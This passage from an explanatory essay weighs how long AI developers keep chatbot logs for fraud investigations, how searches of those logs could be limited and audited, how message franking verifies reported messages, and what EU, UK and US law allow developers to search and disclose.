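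The main argument against longer storage is that nearly all the conversations belong to innocent people. Thieves, curious employees and courts can only obtain what a company still has. In 2025, a court hearing a lawsuit by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content indefinitely, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI's obligations under the order ended that September, but it still holds some data from April to September, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The lawsuit was unrelated to fraud, which shows that logs can become evidence in disputes users never expected.

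Longer storage can also make searches less accurate. Searching 90 days of outputs instead of 30 would raise the expected number of false matches per report from three to nine. Businesses such as law firms and hospitals may also be unable to use a model that stores their clients' information.

Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its new system, but does not mention consulting victims' groups. Those groups might have asked for longer storage or worried about their own conversations with Claude.

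For fraud, the case for keeping everyone's conversations longer is weak while so few victims' reports reach developers. Sending reports faster and preserving matches early could save many of the same sessions with much less intrusion on privacy. Longer storage of flagged content is easier to defend, but it may still affect many people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of reasons in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Even a small error rate would affect thousands of innocent customers.

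### Limits on a search

When the developer runs the search itself, as in the planted-marker protocol, a bank or police force doesn't see other customers' conversations. But this doesn't protect customers from the developer's own staff. Under Anthropic's June rules, only a small group of approved reviewers could read the stored conversations, and a log that they could not alter recorded every access.

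A narrow time window protects more people by leaving most conversations out of the search, though it can miss messages written in advance.

Independent authorisation addresses a different risk, that someone requests a search for a bad reason. A judge could refuse a ministry that wanted to identify a journalist. For the developer's own searches, a privacy officer outside the investigation team could decide whether staff may read a match. Approval could take days or weeks, so the developer should preserve the session first.

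Audits happen too late to prevent a bad search, but they can discourage future ones. An auditor could take a random sample of searches and check that each began with a real report and covered no more time than necessary, and that staff read only relevant sessions. Outside auditors would be more convincing than the company's own, especially when the company is investigating itself.

### Proving that a reported message is real

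Encrypted messaging apps have another problem, because the platform can't see whether a reported message is genuine. In 2016, Facebook introduced a solution called message franking for encrypted Messenger chats. Suppose Clara sends Paul a message *m* through such an app:

1. Clara's app picks a random key *k* and calculates a tag, t = H(k, m), where H is a hash that uses a key. It encrypts *m* and *k* for Paul, but leaves *t* visible to the platform.
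2. The platform can't work out the message from *t*. It uses its own secret key *K* to calculate a second tag, s = H(K, t, sender, recipient, time), and delivers everything to Paul.
3. Paul's app decrypts *m* and *k*, and checks that they produce *t*. If they don't, the app rejects the message, so Clara can't send him one that he is unable to report.
4. If Paul reports the message, his app sends the platform *m*, *k* and both tags. The platform recalculates the tags to confirm that Clara's account sent exactly those words at that time.

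The platform learns nothing about the messages that Paul doesn't report, and it doesn't have to store any of them. If it passed the report to an AI developer, it could vouch for the text and give the exact time, so the developer could search a much narrower range of logs.

Franking proves who sent a message but not who wrote it. A competitor who wanted to frame the travel agency could send the agency's advertisement from one of their own accounts to another, then report it with valid tags. The platform would have to notice that the same person controlled both accounts. An AI developer also cannot expect a similar tag on a chatbot's answer to reach Paul, because the worker copies only the words.

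### What the law allows

European and American law both give developers considerable freedom to search their own logs, but American law in particular restricts what they may then disclose.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers foreign companies that offer services to people there. A developer needs a legal basis to search personal data, and the most likely one is its "legitimate interests". The GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as such interests. But the search must be necessary, and the developer must weigh its interests against its users' rights. A search of one hour for a single letter would pass this test more easily than a permanent search of every conversation. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, but it doesn't set a number of days.

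Britain has kept most of these rules, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the balancing test for using personal data to detect or prevent crime, though the use must still be necessary.

European law is less clear about the most sensitive parts of the logs. Information about health, religion or sex life has extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to use it. Romance scams and ordinary chatbot conversations contain many such details. The exception for legal claims may not cover a routine search for an offender. Private companies also need specific legal authority to handle data about criminal offences, and it is debatable when suspicion alone counts as such data. Sharing a list of suspected scammers is therefore riskier than sharing the address of a fake trading site.

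Messaging platforms face separate confidentiality rules. A temporary EU exemption that allowed them to scan private messages for child abuse images has lapsed, according to the website carrying IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The confidentiality rules were written for communication between people and probably don't cover a conversation with a chatbot. But they could leave platforms with fewer leads from scanning, which would make reports from recipients more important.

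The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer's freedom to search depends largely on its contracts and on state law. OpenAI's US policy allows it to monitor content to prevent fraud. It also lets the company share personal data for that purpose with authorities, "industry peers" and others, where the law permits.

The main federal limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public may voluntarily disclose the contents of messages. They may do so with a user's consent, to protect their own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Paul's loss of £18,000 is not such an emergency. Companies may also give police evidence of a crime that they came across by accident, but a company that had deliberately searched for Clara's letters would find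 that hard to claim.

The Act's rules are looser for account details such as an email address. A developer may give these to a bank or another developer, but generally may give them to the government only in response to a legal demand or under one of a few exceptions. It could therefore be easier for OpenAI to give a scammer's email address to WhatsApp than to the police.

Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed, and whether it covers them is not settled. Anthropic sorts government requests into content, other records and emergencies, much as the Act does, which suggests that the company follows similar rules in practice. The law on child abuse is much clearer. Companies must report apparent abuse images to NCMEC, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for this purpose even when a customer has a zero-retention contract.

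The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government and by companies acting on its behalf, but not searches that a company chooses to make itself. A police request to find every account that received a certain phrase resembles a "reverse" search, in which police ask a search engine company who looked for particular words. American courts have disagreed about how far the Constitution protects people from these searches. It is therefore legally safer for a developer to search on its own initiative after a bank's report than at a detective's request, and it would be sensible to insist on a warrant before running the detective's search.
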